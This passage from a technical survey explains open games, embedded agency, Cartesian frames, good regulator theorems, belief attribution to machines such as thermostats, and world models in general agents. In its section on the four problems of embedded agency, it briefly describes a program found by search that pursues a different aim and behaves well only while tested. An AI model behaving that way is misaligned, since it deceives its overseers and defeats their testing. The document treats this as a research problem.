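Payoff functions are also much larger messages than derivatives, since they contain an entry for every outcome. In the simple version of the theory, every player sees everyone's payoffs, and all games must use the same set of payoffs, which Capucci admits defeats the point of compositionality. He expects a refined version to remove these restrictions. He leaves it to later work to derive Nash equilibria as behaviours in Myers' sense, which would explain how the equilibria of a composite depend on those of its parts.

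Others had noticed the missing dynamics earlier. *Cyber Kittens, or Some First Steps Towards Categorical Cybernetics* (St. Clere Smithe, 2021) defines a cybernetic system as an open game together with a dynamical system that realises it. The paper applies this definition to models of the brain, in which an organism infers the causes of what it senses and acts on its expectations.

### Chance and private information

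Some games, such as matching pennies, where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ, have no equilibrium unless players can choose at random. In the entry game, random choices also let the incumbent threaten to fight with probability p. The entrant's expected payoff from entering is then (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, so staying out is an equilibrium whenever p is at least ½.

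Joe Bolt, Hedges and Philipp Zahn extended the theory to players with private information in *Bayesian open games* (2019). Suppose that with probability p the incumbent is a tough firm, which earns 2 from a price war, and that only the incumbent knows its type. A tough incumbent fights and an ordinary one accommodates, so the entrant's expected payoff from entering is again 1 − 2p. The entrant stays out if p is above ½, but now the threat of a price war is credible, because a tough incumbent would fight. Because the incumbent's type is random, the theory uses optics instead of lenses.

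Each such change used to require proving the basic theorems again. *Compositional Game Theory, Compositionally* (2021) avoids this with a modular definition, in which the two-way process, the equilibrium condition and the treatment of strategies can vary separately. *A Category Theoretic Approach to Approximate Game Theory* (2025) extends open games to approximation.

### Software

Calculating with open games by hand is slow and error-prone, so Ghani and colleagues developed the definitions alongside a prototype in Haskell. They planned an editor for diagrams, a compiler and an engine to simulate games and check equilibria. This work grew into the open game engine, an open-source library whose examples include auctions. Hedges, Zahn and others have proposed using open games to model institutions made up of many linked games. 20squares, a company that Zahn co-founded, has used the engine to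 analyse blockchain protocols.

The engine mainly checks strategies that a modeller supplies, reporting whether any player could gain by deviating. Finding equilibria is much harder. An incumbent that can observe ten different prices and choose among ten replies has 10¹⁰ strategies, but testing its reply to one observed price takes only ten comparisons. In 2016 Ghani and colleagues hoped that algorithms could find equilibria faster by using the way a game is composed, since the known hardness results concern games without such structure. They did not show that this works. The engine is also limited by the definition it uses, so a test of one decision at a time can miss a player who would gain only by changing two together.

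### Where the goal sits

Players in an arena need not maximise their payoffs. In one of Ghani and colleagues' examples, each player's outcome is the other player's choice. The same diagram represents a coordination game if both players want to match, and matching pennies if one wants to match and the other wants to differ.

We can change the entry game in the same way by making the incumbent prefer whatever leaves the entrant worst off. The arena, including the moves and payoffs, stays the same. This incumbent fights after entry, so its threat is now credible, the entrant stays out, and (out, fight) is the only equilibrium. In Capucci's version, the preference is part of the machine that revises the strategies, but the modeller still has to choose it, just as they have to choose the loss of a neural network.

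## Carrying an umbrella, or where an agent ends

The firms in the entry game have boundaries because a modeller drew them. A real firm consists of people, buildings and bank accounts in the same world as its competitors, and nothing in that world marks where the firm stops. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) sets out the problems such an agent faces.

They compare two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold every possible game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world that she wants to change. She has no fixed channels for input and output, she is smaller than her surroundings, she can reason about herself and improve herself, and she consists of the same kind of parts as everything else. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised learner that considers every computable environment, is a good theory of Alexei, but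 no computer could run it, so it can't be part of any environment it considers. Demski and Garrabrant know of no comparable theory for Emmy. They divide the gap into four parts:

- Decision theory: how to compare actions when the agent's choice is one more fact about the world.
- Embedded world-models: how to think about a world that doesn't fit in the agent's head.
- Robust delegation: how to build, or become, a more capable successor that keeps the original goals.
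- Subsystem alignment: how to stop the agent's own parts from working against it.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that several failures people had informally attributed to AIXI do occur. They focus on a variant that predicts its own actions and observations with a single probability distribution, so removing the split between agent and environment from the predictions is not enough to solve the problem.

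### Two options and two kinds of weather

Garrabrant's own attempt at the missing boundary is the theory of Cartesian frames, which he introduced in a series of posts that begins with *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*. The theory starts from a set W of possible worlds, each of which can be a complete history. A frame over W consists of:

- a set A of options for the agent;
- a set E of options for the environment;
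- a function that gives a world a·e for each a in A and e in E.

In his main example, the agent either carries an umbrella or doesn't, and it either rains or stays sunny. There are four worlds: ur, us, nr and ns, where u means umbrella, n none, r rain and s sun. If the agent must choose without knowing the weather, the frame is this matrix:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| None | nr | ns |

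The agent can ensure a set S of worlds if some row lies entirely inside S. It can prevent S if some row lies entirely outside S, and it controls S if it can do both. Here it controls whether it has an umbrella, and nothing else. If the agent knows the weather, it has two more options:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| None | nr | ns |
| Umbrella only if it rains | ur | ns |
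| Umbrella only if it's sunny | nr | us |

Now it also controls whether its umbrella matches the weather, since the third row lies inside {ur, ns} and the fourth lies outside.

A frame contains no signals, so observation has to be defined too. The agent can observe S if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, it has an option that gives the same world as a₀ whenever the resulting world is in S and the same world as a₁ whenever it isn't. With four rows the agent can observe whether it rains, but with two it can't. Adding only the third row isn't enough, because no row then combines "none" in the rain with "umbrella" in the sun. So the agent can observe whatever it can freely make its choice depend on.

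It follows that an agent can't observe anything it controls. Suppose an agent can observe S, and that in some column e, a₀·e is inside S and a₁·e is outside. Consider the option that follows a₁ inside S and a₀ outside it. If its result in column e were in S, it would equal a₁·e, which is outside S. If its result were outside S, it would equal a₀·e, which is inside. Both cases are contradictory, so every column lies entirely inside S or entirely outside it. But an agent that controls S has one row entirely inside S and another entirely outside, so every column contains results both inside and outside S.

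An agent with only one option observes everything and controls nothing, while an agent that picks the world by itself controls everything and observes nothing. Garrabrant adds a third column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. The agent then controls nothing, because every row contains the meteor world, but it can still ensure that it has an umbrella if no meteor strikes.

### Maps between frames and subagents

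A map from a frame with options A and E to one with options B and F consists of two functions, g: A → B and h: F → E, such that for every a in A and f in F

a·h(f) = g(a)⋆f

where ⋆ is the function of the second frame. One function carries the agent's options forward and the other carries the environment's options back, as in a lens. There is a map from the two-row umbrella frame to the four-row one that sends every option to itself. There is no map back, because the small frame has no row that could stand for "umbrella only if it rains". Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, a set of slides, takes the existence of a map to mean that the second agent is at least as strong as the first.

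Mathematicians had already studied frames and these maps as Chu spaces. Transposing the matrix gives another frame, in which the agent and the environment swap roles.

A frame C is a subagent of a frame D if, for every environment e of C, there is a map (g, h) from C to D and an environment f of D with h(f) = e. This means that C's agent could face any of its possible situations while acting as D's agent. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) distinguishes two special cases.

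One is commitment, which deletes rows. An agent that knows the weather but promises to ignore it goes from the four-row frame to the two-row frame. The other is membership of a team. Suppose two people share the umbrella, and one decides what to do if it rains and the other what to do if it's sunny. Together they have all four options. For the first person, the second one's decision belongs to the environment:

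| | Rain | Sun, the other takes it | Sun, the other leaves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take it if it rains | ur | us | ns |
| Leave it if it rains | nr | us | ns |

This person can observe the rain but controls nothing, since both rows contain a sunny world. Garrabrant and his co-authors prove that every subagent arises from making a commitment and then joining a team.

A subagent can be as powerful as the agent it is part of. In *Subagents of Cartesian Frames*, Alice can choose cake, choose pie or leave the choice to Bob, and they form a team that ends up with cake or pie. Alice is a subagent of the team. But if she commits never to ask Bob, she has exactly the team's two options, so the team is also a subagent of Alice.

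### A boundary drawn first or last

For Libkind and Myers, every system belongs to an interface, so the boundary comes first. Polynomial trees let an interface change, and *Polynomial Life* (2021) describes acting as changing the shape of one's boundary, but both start with a boundary. A frame starts with the worlds instead. The four umbrella worlds, like the counter's four states, can be split into two two-valued parts in three ways. Either part can be the agent's, which gives six two-by-two frames that use each world once.

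A closed wiring diagram with two empty boxes also gives a frame. The rows are the machines that fit the agent's box, the columns are the machines that fit the environment's box, and each entry is the resulting run. The wrapper that moved the sensor into the thermostat is a map of frames, where g adds the sensor to a thermostat and h turns a room that shows its temperature into one that shows cold, ok or hot. The equation for maps means both versions have the same run, as they did when we tried them.

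Going the other way is harder because a frame has no states, update rule or signals. Pushing a button every day for five years can be a single option. *Category-theory-first approaches*, which contains the last post of Garrabrant's series and his notes on open problems, recovers some of this structure from the worlds. For example, Yosef picks the first digit of a three-digit binary number, Zoe picks the second, and Yosef picks the third. Yosef can't observe the second digit in his frame, because he would have to make his first digit depend on it. If we move the first digit into the environment, Yosef has 16 options, one for each rule that produces a third digit from the first two, and he can observe the second digit. In general, as more of the past moves into the environment, an agent observes more and controls less. A thermostat can likewise both measure and change the temperature, because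 it measures the present temperature and changes a later one.

Frames make it possible to compare boundaries, but they don't determine which one to use. They also require the modeller to describe worlds that never happen. The thermostat and its room have one run from each starting state, so to build a frame with two rows, the modeller has to specify what a different thermostat would have done.

### The four problems again

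Emmy needs a way to evaluate actions that she won't take. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with a program that can take $5 or $10 and is meant to get as much money as possible. The program has access to its own source code and searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "taking 5 gives x, and taking 10 gives y", with x larger than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the sentence "taking 5 gives 5, and taking 10 gives 0".

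1. If P has a proof, then the program, given enough time, finds it and takes the 5.
2. The first half of P is then true. So is the second half, because the program doesn't take the 10, and in logic a false condition implies anything.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true, and the program can prove this too.
4. Löb's theorem states that whenever a system proves "if P has a proof, then P", it also proves P.

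The program therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

The models in the earlier cases cannot go wrong like this because each already contains the payoff of every action, an open game in its continuation and a frame in its matrix. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if we can try different agents in a problem, we have already done most of the work by cutting an agent-shaped hole in it.

The choice between two matrices can even decide which action is better, though both are legitimate frames. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the agent to also take an open box containing $1,000. With the columns "full" and "empty", taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each column. With a single column, "the predictor is right", taking one box gives $1,000,000 and taking both gives $1,000.

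The machinery helps more with levels of description. If we care only about staying dry, ur, us and ns become one world and nr becomes another. After we remove duplicate rows, the two-row and four-row frames are identical, so knowing the weather doesn't help, and always carrying the umbrella is as good as any option. If the worlds also include the nuisance of carrying it in the sun, carrying it only in the rain is better. Garrabrant and his co-authors connect this to the statistician Leonard Savage's question of what guarantees that the best act in a simplified problem is best in the full one. Frames let us state the question precisely, but they don't provide the guarantee.

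Maps between machines also relate levels, but only when the levels match exactly. No machine with finitely many states exactly matches the thermostat's room, for example. Demski and Garrabrant expect such mismatches to be normal in an agent's models of the world.

Logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from one's own beliefs, is outside all of this. A theory that composes functions takes their values as known, whereas an agent smaller than its world may know the rules and be unable to work out the result. Garrabrant calls connecting frames to logical uncertainty "a major open problem", since frames assume worlds that are possible but not real. (Whether a machine's states can be read as beliefs at all is a separate question.)

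Composition doesn't give an agent self-knowledge either. As Waites explains, the agent that denied any compaction had a memory that started with the summary, so it couldn't compare the summary with anything earlier.

Assume-guarantee certificates help with delegation. The proof about the two controllers with k = 0.4 still holds if we replace one of them with any machine that has the same certificate, whatever its internals. This is close to what Demski and Garrabrant call Vingean reflection, which means trusting a successor without predicting exactly what it will do. But somebody has to prove the certificate. If the agent proves it itself, Löb's theorem is again an obstacle, because an agent that trusts its future self on the ground that it trusts its own reasoning is inconsistent. Someone also has to write the goal down, and people often can't. Waites's agents can pin documents so that compaction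 copies them word for word, but a later self may still understand the instructions differently.

Subsystems look like the best fit, since nested boxes and subagents are both parts inside a whole. Garrabrant and his co-authors hope that frames will let us ask how much a group's success depends on each member sharing its aims. But Demski and Garrabrant worry most about parts that nobody meant to create. A designer who searches through many programs for one that works may find one that pursues a different aim and behaves well only while someone is testing it. In a wiring diagram, this program sits inside a single box. The thermostat with a fuse has the same problem, since in a room that starts at 18 degrees it always runs exactly like the plain one.

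Longer tests don't solve this in general. Demski and Garrabrant consider programs of a given length that are supposed to print 1s and never a 0. Among those that eventually print a 0, the longest delay before it appears grows with program length faster than any computable function. Reading the code could settle many cases, but behaviour trees omit the code by design.

### Joining the two approaches

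Nobody appears to have published a theory that gives frames the dynamics of wiring diagrams, but people in both fields have suggested trying. One proposal in online discussions among alignment researchers is to use Myers' double-categorical theory to describe world-states that split into agents and environments in several ways. Garrabrant writes in his notes that someone better at category theory could greatly improve frames by rebuilding them from the ground up. He also says it "would not surprise" him if frames helped with subsystem alignment.

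He was more cautious about doing the rebuilding himself. In 2021 he presented finite factored sets, a later framework that infers an order in time from which independent factors determine each fact. In the AXRP interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), he explained that he had worked out much of the categorical version but used plain sets because category theory would have added prerequisites, and he kept changing his definitions when he used it. He would welcome somebody else converting the framework and expected the result to be "pretty nice". He also said that he keeps returning to the boundary between agent and environment, even when he works on more practical questions such as how to tell whether a system plans only a short way ahead.

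Category theorists would change some of the definitions. One pointed out in a comment on the post about subagents that the standard notion of a part, a subobject, is stricter than Garrabrant's. Subobjects include agents that lose options or can't distinguish some environments. Garrabrant's definition also includes other cases, including some with no ordinary map from the part to the whole.

In March 2026, Moby-Dick (2026) opened a discussion with *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View*. Baez said there that most people who work on both AI safety and category theory are part of the Safeguarded AI project, which he described as "not exactly" about alignment. Jonty Male replied that agent foundations, the field that looks for the right definitions of agents and concepts, increasingly uses tools from applied category theory.

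## Reading beliefs and goals into a thermostat

Cartesian frames describe what an agent can bring about, but not what it believes or wants. People say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is too cold and "wants" it warmer. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. An observer who takes it ignores a system's physical details, treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and sees whether this improves predictions. Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and others have formalized parts of this idea under the name "as-if agency". They ask which beliefs and goals an observer can consistently attribute to a given machine.

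### Every good regulator

An earlier answer came from cybernetics. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator whose action and a system's state together determine an outcome. They measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is lowest when the outcome is always the same. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the system's state, and they call such a regulator a model of the system.

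Suppose that the weather is cold or hot with equal probability, and the regulator can use a gas heater, an electric heater or a fan. Either heater makes a cold day comfortable, and the fan does the same for a hot one. The proof has two steps:

1. If an optimal regulator sometimes responded to the same weather with actions that led to different outcomes, shifting probability towards the likelier outcome would lower the entropy. So all its actions in the same weather must lead to the same outcome.
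2. We can then keep one action for each kind of weather and drop the rest, which leaves a function such as "cold → gas, hot → fan".

The gap is in the second step. A regulator that tosses a coin between the two heaters on cold days is just as successful, but its action is not a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby admit this and call such regulators "unnecessarily complex". The theorem therefore covers only some good regulators, as Baez and John Wentworth pointed out in blog posts.

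The conclusion is also weak because a function can be constant. In a building that stays comfortable by itself, a regulator that always does nothing counts as a model of the weather. Low entropy doesn't require a good outcome, since a house that is always freezing has an entropy of zero. The blog post *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls the result "correct but trivial and not very interesting". *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the theorem to outcomes that are partly random.

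### Good sets and regulating sets

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) replaces the function with beliefs that change over time. The agent is a Moore machine with states X, readout r and update u. The environment is a Mealy machine with states Y and a function e that takes the environment's state and the agent's action and returns the next state and a reading. For the thermostat's room, e(n, on) returns the state n + 1 and e(n, off) returns n − 1, both with the reading for n.

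An observer then chooses a good set G, which contains the joint states of agent and environment that count as success. A regulating set R is a set of joint states with three properties:

- It is not empty.
- It lies inside G.
- It is forward-closed, meaning that if the pair is in R now, it is in R at the next step.

The agent is a good regulator for G if at least one regulating set exists. Let G be the set of joint states in which the temperature is between 17 and 23 degrees. The 12-step cycle of the thermostat and room stays inside G and repeats forever, so it is a regulating set.

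If G allows only 18 to 22 degrees, there is no regulating set, because every starting state leads to the same cycle, which includes 17 and 23. Whether the thermostat is a good regulator therefore depends on G, which the observer has to supply, as the modeller supplied the players' preferences in the entry game.

G can restrict the agent's state instead of the environment's. An animal that keeps its body temperature steady is a good regulator in this sense, and the theorem still lets us attribute beliefs about its surroundings to it.

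### Beliefs as sets of possibilities

The interpretation map ψ assigns to each state x of the agent the set of environment states that can occur with x in R:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

In the 12-step cycle, the heater is on at 17 to 22 degrees and off at 18 to 23. So the on state gets the belief "between 17 and 22", and the off state gets "between 18 and 23". Virgo and colleagues call such beliefs possibilistic because they include what could be the case but not how probable it is.

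For this to count as belief, ψ must change as a careful reasoner's knowledge would. Suppose a reasoner knows that the environment's state is in a set B, takes action a and then receives the reading s. The reasoner can conclude that the new state is in

update(B, a, s) = {y′ : e(y, a) = (y′, s) for some y in B}

The map ψ is consistent if, for every state x and reading s, the set update(ψ(x), r(x), s) lies inside ψ(u(x, s)).

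For example, suppose the thermostat is in the state on and the reading is hot. Of the temperatures between 17 and 22 degrees, only 22 reads hot, and the heater raises it to 23. The thermostat switches to the state off, and the belief for that state, "between 18 and 23", includes 23. The table gives all six cases.

| State | Reading | Temperatures that fit | One step later | Next state | Its belief |
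|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | cold | 17, 18 | 18, 19 | on | 17 to 22 |
| on | ok | 19 to 21 | 20 to 22 | on | 17 to 22 |
| on | hot | 22 | 23 | off | 18 to 23 |
| off | cold | 18 | 17 | on | 17 to 22 |
| off | ok | 19 to 21 | 18 to 20 | off | 18 to 23 |
| off | hot | 22, 23 | 21, 22 | off | 18 to 23 |

After the third case, a perfect reasoner would know the temperature is exactly 23, but the thermostat's new state corresponds to a much vaguer belief. The definition permits this because it requires only that the new belief include every remaining possibility. Virgo and colleagues describe this as forgetting, which a two-state machine can't avoid.

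### Why no good regulator escapes

The theorem says that an agent is a good regulator exactly when it is a "subjective" good regulator, meaning that its attributed beliefs always imply that its attributed goal is met. The goal is a second map, φ, where φ(x) contains every y for which (x, y) is in G. The proof matches the three properties of R with three properties of ψ:

- R is forward-closed exactly when ψ is consistent.
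- R lies inside G exactly when ψ(x) lies inside φ(x) for every x.
- R is non-empty exactly when some ψ(x) is non-empty.

The last two follow directly from the definitions. For the first, "y is in ψ(x)" and "(x, y) is in R" are the same statement, so forward-closure means that whenever y is in ψ(x), the next y′ is in the belief of the next agent state. The consistency condition is the same requirement, stated for one reading at a time. The argument uses no facts about how the agent works, so it doesn't need the extra assumptions of earlier theorems.

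The beliefs can therefore also be almost empty of content. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has a single state. Its belief is always the whole regulating set, and the theorem attributes to it only the reasoning that if the door's state is in R now, it will still be in R later. A detective, who rules out suspects as clues come in, is at the other extreme. The thermostat is close to the doorstop, since each of its states rules out only one of the seven temperatures from 17 to 23.

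The beliefs also need not be true, because an observer can interpret a machine as having beliefs about one environment while it sits in another. If somebody moves the thermostat into a cold store, the table still describes it as having consistent beliefs about a heated room.

### Beliefs with probabilities

The 2025 theorem builds on *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021), in which each state of a machine stands for a probability distribution over something hidden. An interpretation consists of this map from states to distributions and a model of how the hidden thing changes and produces readings. It is consistent if, after each reading, the machine's new state stands for the distribution that Bayes' rule gives. When the hidden thing can change over time, this kind of inference is called Bayesian filtering.

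One of their examples is a machine that counts the heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. Suppose it has counted three heads and one tail. Here are two consistent readings of that state:

- The coin has an unknown bias, and every bias was equally likely at the start. The next toss then lands heads with probability 4/6, or about 0.67.
- The coin is one of two kinds, which land heads two thirds and one third of the time, and both were equally likely at the start. The first kind now has probability 0.8, and the next toss lands heads with probability 0.6.

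The machine's workings don't favour either interpretation, but they do rule some out. In a finite machine, a non-trivial interpretation of this kind requires that some changes of state be impossible. A two-state thermostat with even a tiny chance of ending up in each state after every temperature reading would have only trivial interpretations. This is a severe limit for physical devices, and it comes from requiring exact Bayesian updating.

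Biehl and Virgo (2022) add goals in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an agent gets noisy readings of a hidden state, and its actions affect both the state and the rewards. By their definition, a machine solves a POMDP if its states stand for consistently updated beliefs and it always outputs the best action for its current belief.

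Their example comes from a 1978 paper by Edward Sondik, with two hidden states, two actions and two readings. The machine's state is a number m, which stands for the probability that the hidden state is 1. It outputs action 1 if m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. Suppose m is 0.5, so the machine outputs action 2:

1. According to the model, the hidden state is then 1 with probability 0.5·0.5 + 0.5·0.4 = 0.45.
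2. Reading 1 has probability 0.9 if the hidden state is 1, and 0.4 if it is 2.
3. If the machine receives reading 1, Bayes' rule gives 0.405/(0.405 + 0.22) = 0.648.
4. The machine's own update rule is 9/5 − 72/(5m + 60), which is also 0.648.

If it receives reading 2 twice instead, m falls to 0.12 and then to about 0.105, and the output changes to action 1. (The paper lists the payoffs as rewards, but this policy is optimal only if they are costs.)

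The payoffs exist only in the interpretation, and the machine never receives them. The hidden state need not exist either. Biehl and Virgo therefore ask whether the physical dynamics are consistent with a set of beliefs and goals, whereas Dennett asks whether attributing them improves predictions. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) drops internal states and interprets only what an outsider can observe, so two machines with the same behaviour tree must get the same interpretation.

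### The internal model principle

The internal model principle, which goes back to Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham in the 1970s, is control theory's version of Conant and Ashby's claim. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) restates it with the maps between systems that Myers uses. In this version, a model of a system is a smaller system together with a map from the original system onto it that respects the updates.

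Suppose the weather alternately pushes a room's temperature up and down by one degree, and a heat pump also pushes it up or down by one degree at each step. The room's deviation from its target is the sum of their latest pushes. The pump cools after a positive deviation, heats after a negative one, and reverses its push when the deviation is zero. From any start, the deviation reaches zero within a few steps and stays there. The pump then alternates without needing any information from the room, and its push is always the opposite of the weather's. The pump's two states therefore track the weather's, which makes the pump a model of the weather.

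The general principle rests on four assumptions:

- An environment disturbs a plant (the thing under control), nothing affects the environment, and the controller observes the plant.
- From every start, the whole system eventually reaches the target states and stays there.
- Once there, the controller's next state no longer depends on what it observes.
- The environment's state then determines the state of everything else.

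Baltieri and colleagues prove that under the first three assumptions, the controller contains a model of the whole system, including itself. Adding the fourth gives a model of the environment alone, but they find this assumption hard to motivate. They also call the third assumption strong, since a controller that has to keep reacting to noise violates it. The thermostat violates it even without noise, because its behavior within the cycle still depends on the reading, staying on at 21 degrees and switching off at 22.

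They also show that every model of this kind gives a possibilistic version of Bayesian filtering that, oddly, ignores its observations. In these models, the beliefs of different states can't overlap. For the pump, for example, "heating" stands for "the weather is cooling", and "cooling" stands for the opposite. The thermostat's beliefs overlap from 18 to 22 degrees, so they don't come from a model of this kind.

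### Building the beliefs in

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience associated with Karl Friston, starts with beliefs. Each agent has a generative model, which predicts what it will sense, and chooses actions that it predicts will keep its sensations close to its expectations. The usual versions give each agent a fixed set of actions and observations, but these can change, as when somebody gets on a bicycle. To describe such cases, Smithe (2024), in *Structured Active Inference*, replaces the fixed sets with a polynomial. This extends his *Polynomial Life*, in which a hedgehog that rolls into a ball changes which signals can reach it.

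In Smithe's definition, an agent with interface p has two parts:

- a generative model, which is a random Moore machine with interface p and some set S of states;
- a controller, which is a Moore machine with interface [p, y] whose states are the probability distributions over S.

Each output of the interface [p, y] is a way of closing off p, so a model with interface p and a controller with interface [p, y] together form a closed system that the agent can run forward to make predictions. For a thermostat, p is 3y², the interface of the room, because the model has to predict readings from actions. Then [p, y] is 8y³. Each output is a plan that assigns on or off to each of the three readings, and each input is a reading. The controller's update revises its belief, and its output is the plan it chooses.

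Smithe also sketches manager agents, which join lower-level agents into a larger one and may change how they are connected. He suggests stating goals as formal conditions, so that a program could check an agent's plans against them. He announced all this as work in progress. The beliefs in these agents are the controller's states by definition, so they need no interpretation map, but someone still has to choose the model and the goal.

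### How much the attribution explains

A sceptic can object that beliefs supplied by an observer explain little. We found the thermostat's beliefs by running the thermostat and the room together, so we can't learn anything new from them about what the two will do.

A timer that turns the heater on and off at alternate steps, ignoring the readings, makes the objection stronger. If it starts at 20 degrees with the heater on, the temperature alternates between 20 and 21 forever. Its largest regulating set for 17 to 23 degrees assigns the belief "between 17 and 22" to the on state and "between 18 and 23" to the off state, the same beliefs as for the thermostat. Unlike the timer, the thermostat returns to the good range from any starting temperature. The beliefs omit this difference because the definition of a good regulator requires success from only one start.

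Virgo and colleagues accept that the observer has to choose the agent's boundary, what the agent is trying to do and how it does it. Following Dennett, they reply that an interpretation is possible only because of regularities in the system's behaviour, and that these regularities belong to the system itself. This is supported by the 256 two-state machines with the thermostat's interface, of which 96 have a regulating set for 17 to 23 degrees and 160 have none. The machine that heats a hot room and lets a cold one cool is among the 160, so an observer who says that it keeps the room between 17 and 23 degrees is wrong. But the same machine is a good regulator for "below 10 degrees", since once it is off in a cold room it stays off.

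The reply shows that these attributions can be false, but not that they are useful. The timer suggests that for simple machines they often aren't useful. Virgo and colleagues suggest removing the observer by studying every possible boundary, goal and regulating set together, or by scoring the choices numerically.

### World models that leave a trace

Machine learning has a stronger result for more capable agents. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove that an agent able to pursue a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model that predicts the consequences of actions, and they give an algorithm that recovers this model from the agent's choices. The term "world model" is often used more loosely in machine learning. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), it covers predictive models of dynamics, video generators,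 learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together.

The method is to offer the agent pairs of goals and see which it pursues. For example, the unreliable heater lights nine times in ten, and the agent can aim for either more than k successes in 100 attempts or at most k. An agent that picks the likelier goal chooses "more than k" for every k up to 89 and "at most k" from 90 on, so we can infer from its choices that the heater lights about 90% of the time.

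Here the model comes from the agent's behaviour instead of an observer's choice of good set, and it has to be roughly accurate because an agent with wrong probabilities would choose badly. This requires a much stronger assumption about the agent. The method doesn't apply to the thermostat, which pursues one fixed pattern and accepts no goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to settings that involve chance. This is closer to the situation of the thermostat, which sees only three readings, but the agent must still be general.
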